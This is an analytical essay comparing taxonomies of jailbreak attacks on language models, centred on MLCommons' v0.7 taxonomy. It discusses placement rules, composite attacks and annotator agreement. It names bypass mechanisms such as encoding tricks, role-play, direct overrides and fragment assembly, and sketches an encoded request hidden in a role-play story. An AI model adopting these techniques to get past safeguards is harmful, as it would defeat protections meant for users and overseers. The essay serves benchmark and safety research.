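MLCommons grouped the attacks in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark under informal labels, so users couldn't tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted. In February 2026 it published version 0.7, which it announced as a taxonomy and a method for later benchmarks to use, "not a Benchmark release."

In the accompanying paper, Maple and colleagues argue that without fixed categories, a model can seem safer only because the mix of attacks has changed. Suppose 30% of role-play attacks and 10% of encoding attacks succeed against a model. On a benchmark with 80% role-play and 20% encoding attacks, the overall success rate would be 26%. If the benchmark's next release had 40% role-play and 60% encoding attacks, the rate would fall to 18%, even though the model hadn't changed.

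They set six requirements for a taxonomy that could prevent this:

- It covers only single prompts from a user.
- Its top level sorts attacks by how the prompt gets past safeguards.
- Each prompt belongs to exactly one leaf, the lowest level of the hierarchy.
- Each division of a group uses a single criterion.
- Each category contains prompts that a tester can actually run.
- The categories together cover the major ways of bypassing safeguards.

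Maple and colleagues checked eight earlier schemes against this list. Four met one requirement, three met two, and one met three. Their own taxonomy met all six, as expected, since they wrote the requirements for the benchmark they were planning. Some of the earlier schemes, such as Hong and colleagues', deliberately break the one-leaf rule. The comparison shows that none of the eight was ready for this use, but it is weak evidence of their quality for other uses.

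### How the taxonomy was built

Maple and colleagues searched four academic databases for English-language sources from 2015 to 2025. They added curated lists from GitHub because several important attacks had circulated among practitioners before anyone formally published them. They used a separate rule to include attacks that had quickly become prominent, for example through press coverage or warnings from software vendors.

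They drafted a hierarchy from existing knowledge and then tried to place real attacks in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged groups only if that failed. They repeated this until a full round needed no changes and every attack in the collection fitted exactly one leaf.

Maple and colleagues' taxonomy meets that last condition partly because they left out the attacks that were hardest to place. They excluded sources that didn't describe an attack in enough detail to place it unambiguously, and they set aside prompts that combine several techniques without a clearly dominant one.

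The resulting taxonomy has four families, each of which divides into two categories:

| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning | Plain changes; changes designed to transfer between prompts and models |
| Encoding abuse | Hides or transforms the request through codes, special characters or rigid formats | Unicode and encoding tricks; wrappers and schemas |
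| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or adopt another role | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | Relies on how the parts of a prompt are arranged | Misleading context; assembly from fragments |

The eight categories contain 17 subcategories, four of them in the perturbation family. Plain changes are either small edits to characters or local rewording. Transferable changes are either adversarial triggers, which are added strings found by systematic search, or paraphrases that work across many prompts.

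Maple and colleagues want placement to depend only on observable properties of the prompt, but some of these boundaries don't follow that principle. Plain changes are made by hand for one prompt, while transferable ones usually come from automated rewriting or long testing campaigns. Because this distinction depends on how the prompt was produced, a person who sees only a reworded sentence can't tell which category it belongs to.

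Coverage poses a similar difficulty. Maple and colleagues name translation among the major kinds of attack that a taxonomy should cover, but they exclude attacks that use other languages from the scope of their own, so it has no category for a request translated into Zulu.

The taxonomy also gives each mechanism a prevalence value, which is its share of the evidence, according to Maple and colleagues' report on v1.0. A high value does not necessarily mean that a mechanism is dangerous, because researchers may write often about one that attackers seldom use or that seldom works. The team also added examples in later rounds to fill gaps in coverage, which would raise the values of rare mechanisms.

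### Placing one composite attack

Suppose a user encodes a harmful request and puts it inside a story in which the model plays a character who has to read the message. The prompt is within the taxonomy's scope because it is a single English message that involves no outside tools. It could go under encoding abuse because the request is encoded, or under overt carriers because the model plays a role. It could arguably also go under composition and ordering, since that family includes scenarios built around a harmful core.

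The rule is to choose the dominant mechanism, which Maple and colleagues describe as the main way the unsafe intent gets past the model's guardrails. When a prompt contains both code and a story, an annotator can't tell from the text which one the attack depends on. To find out, a researcher would have to test them separately and together.

The answer could also depend on the model. On a model that decodes the code well, the code alone might succeed on 40% of requests and the story alone on 10%, so the prompt would go under encoding abuse. On a weaker model that can hardly decode it, the story might account for most of the success, and the same prompt would go under overt carriers. If neither part worked without the other, there would be no dominant mechanism and the taxonomy would exclude the prompt.

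An organisation can decide in advance that, say, any attack combining encoding and role-play is labelled as encoding. Annotators would then agree, and results from different releases would be comparable. But the label would reflect the convention, so it would no longer show why the attack worked.

Other schemes handle such prompts differently. *JailBound* (2026), an evaluation of language models' behaviour under jailbreak attacks, has a separate type for composites. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* would put them in its mixed class. *SoK: PIAtlas* would record both the obfuscation and the fictional situation. Under its rules, annotators decode any hidden text first, because they must read the instruction before applying the other tests.

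In that project's data, only 38.3% of 4,663 prompt-injection templates belonged to a single class, and the median template combined two classes and three techniques. If jailbreaks were similar, a single-label rule would require someone to decide which part was dominant in more than 60% of them, too many to treat as exceptions. Many of these decisions might be easy, since one of the six classes covers ways of phrasing the instruction itself and often accompanies another class.

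What receives the label also matters. The 0.7 paper requires every prompt to have one leaf, whereas v1.0 gives one to each attack. A method such as PAIR can change technique from one attempt to the next, so labelling the method once would put quite different prompts under the same leaf.

### Translating between taxonomies

*Guarding the Guardrails* takes another approach to a common taxonomy. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues link their seven families to the labels in earlier schemes, so that readers can find the same kind of attack under its other names:

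| Family | Some of the earlier labels linked to it |
|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | "Cognitive hacking" in Rao and colleagues; "pretending" in Liu and colleagues |
| Privilege escalation | The type of the same name in Liu and colleagues |
| Persuasion | The 40 techniques of Zeng's group, reduced to six categories with additions from other work |
| Cognitive overload | "Distractor" attacks in Wei and colleagues, for one of its techniques |
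| Encoding and obfuscation | "Orthographic techniques" in Rao and colleagues; "mismatched generalization" in Wei and colleagues |

The remaining two families are goal conflict and data poisoning.

These links are helpful for reading the literature, but they can't always be used to convert one set of labels into another. Giarrusso and colleagues say their "fictional framing" only partly overlaps with "joking pretext" in *Don't Listen To Me*. Someone with prompts labelled "joking pretext" would have to reread them to decide which count as fictional framing.

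Some links also join labels of different kinds. An orthographic technique is visible in the prompt, whereas mismatched generalization is a proposed reason why attacks succeed and covers much more than changes of script or spelling. Linking both to one family is reasonable if the aim is to help readers find related work, but the two labels don't refer to the same set of attacks.

### Agreement between people

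Zhou and colleagues each applied the same written definitions before discussing their differences. After labelling everything else, they returned to borderline cases so that they treated similar methods alike. The definitions are quite concrete for practical properties. For example, a method's interaction label depends on whether the attacker sends one query, several in sequence or several at the same time.

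Having three authors agree on the labels is more careful than having one person assign them, but readers can't judge from the final consensus how reliable the definitions are. The published table would look the same whether the authors had initially agreed on 95% of the labels or 50%. Comparing their initial labels would show the rate of agreement without any new annotation.

Agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake either. Zhou and colleagues say that PAIR exploits attention dilution because the conversation history grows over several turns and lengthens the context. Three people accepted this reason, but it seems to be wrong, because the model writing the prompts keeps this history, while the target sees only the latest prompt. The label may still be defensible, since PAIR's prompts tend to be much longer than the original requests.

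Agreement coefficients for people independently sorting attacks into families are hard to find. The agreement figures that Chu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report are for whether an attack succeeded, and the human raters in the MLCommons v1.0 benchmark also judged responses.

The nearest thing to one comes from research on prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 records for *SoK: PIAtlas*, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels. They compared the results using micro-F1, which falls when the model adds a label the person didn't use or misses one the person did. A value of 1 means complete agreement. The score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the techniques.

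These high figures show that the model can apply the definitions much as their author intended. But the person in the comparison had helped to write the definitions, so the figures don't show that two people who hadn't worked on them would apply them alike. Micro-F1 also doesn't correct for chance. If records have two classes on average and one class occurs in 80% of them, someone who gave every record only that label would score 0.53.

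A proper test would be fairly cheap. Two people who had no part in writing a taxonomy could each place 200 prompts, including composites. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, is

κ = (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*),

where *p* is the share of prompts on which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. If they agreed on 80% and chance agreement was 10%, kappa would be 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.03. The study should report the figure for each level of the hierarchy, since people could agree well on four families and poorly on 17 leaves.

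Testing validity requires different evidence. Damianakis and Psounis made a start by converting attack templates into points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then grouping the points without using their labels. When they instructed the software to represent a prompt's construction rather than its request, agreement between the groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and perfect. The classes therefore reflect real similarities in the texts. But both the labels and the groups came from the texts, so this doesn't show that models respond to the classes differently.

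### How users choose a scheme

Dataset builders often choose a taxonomy because it is convenient for their material. *JailMeter* (2026) uses five attack types from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues because some methods in other taxonomies didn't suit its dataset. This is a sensible reason to choose a taxonomy for a dataset, but it isn't evidence that the taxonomy is more reliable or more valid than the alternatives.

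*JailBound* also has five types: scenario nesting, input fragmentation, prefix injection, code injection and composites. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, has five different types: multi-turn escalation, role and scene manipulation, obfuscation, manipulation of the output format, and a group for framing, authority and emotional pressure. Its developers obtained these by merging existing labels and asking GPT-5 to summarise the result.

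*MultiBreak* has 5,796 entries under multi-turn escalation and only 34 under obfuscation. The MLCommons taxonomy would suit this benchmark poorly because it excludes multi-turn escalation, the largest group. *MultiBreak*'s categories would suit MLCommons equally poorly, since their most important group would be empty.

Purpose also affects how many labels an attack should have. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN lets people attach one or more sets of labels to each vulnerability report, according to its *Taxonomies Tab*. Someone looking for earlier reports on a technique wants to find all of them, including those in which it was only a minor part. For a benchmark that reports a success rate for each category, one label per attack is better, because counting an attack in three categories would make the results harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues chose their two separate labels to compare attacks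 from different papers.

### One standard or several

The strongest reason for a single standard is to make results comparable. Current taxonomies classify even simple techniques differently. Splitting a request into fragments for the model to put together counts as cognitive overload in *Guarding the Guardrails*, composition in MLCommons, obfuscation in *SoK: PIAtlas*, and a separate type in *JailBound*. Three benchmarks could therefore each show good results against "obfuscation" without having tested the same attacks.

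A fixed taxonomy also lets readers see what a benchmark leaves out. The v1.0 results of Maple and colleagues cover eleven attacks, each assigned to one leaf, so at least six of the taxonomy's 17 leaves have no results. Without an agreed list, readers would know only that the benchmark contained eleven attacks.

However, outsiders can't check the placements themselves because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret. Authorised reviewers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. If MLCommons had some of these reviewers place the attacks without seeing the official labels, it could publish the level of agreement without revealing any attack.

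The main argument for having several taxonomies is that developers, moderators and researchers need to group attacks differently. A single standard for all of them would either become very large or force some of them to use groups that don't help. They can use different taxonomies and still compare results if each of them records enough about an attack for the others to relabel it.

Maple and colleagues want to add leaves as new attack mechanisms appear, without moving attacks already placed. This keeps the categories comparable over time but also preserves early mistakes. If experiments showed that role-play prompts work in two different ways, a more valid taxonomy would have to split their category and move its attacks, and results from earlier releases would no longer match the new categories.

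In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis allow for more change. They would add a class if it worked through a mechanism no existing class covers, appeared in at least three independent sources and required a distinct kind of defence. They would merge two classes if models turned out to process them in a single decision. Experiments on models could therefore change the taxonomy, but they don't specify what result would be enough.

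MLCommons could reconcile the two aims by keeping old versions of the taxonomy. It already stores the prompts and responses, so after a revision it could relabel them and publish earlier results under both sets of categories. Readers could then see how much of a change in the results came from the models and how much from the new categories.

Even if everyone applied a placement rule in the same way, the rule would not establish how well one attack represents others in its group. In v1.0, when an attack produced an invalid prompt, MLCommons replaced it with a valid prompt from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the number of prompts in each category constant, but it is harmless only if the two attacks are about equally effective against the models being tested. Attacks in the same family often differ widely in success, as the results of Chu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues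 show. Benchmark developers should test both attacks on the same requests and models before substituting one for the other.
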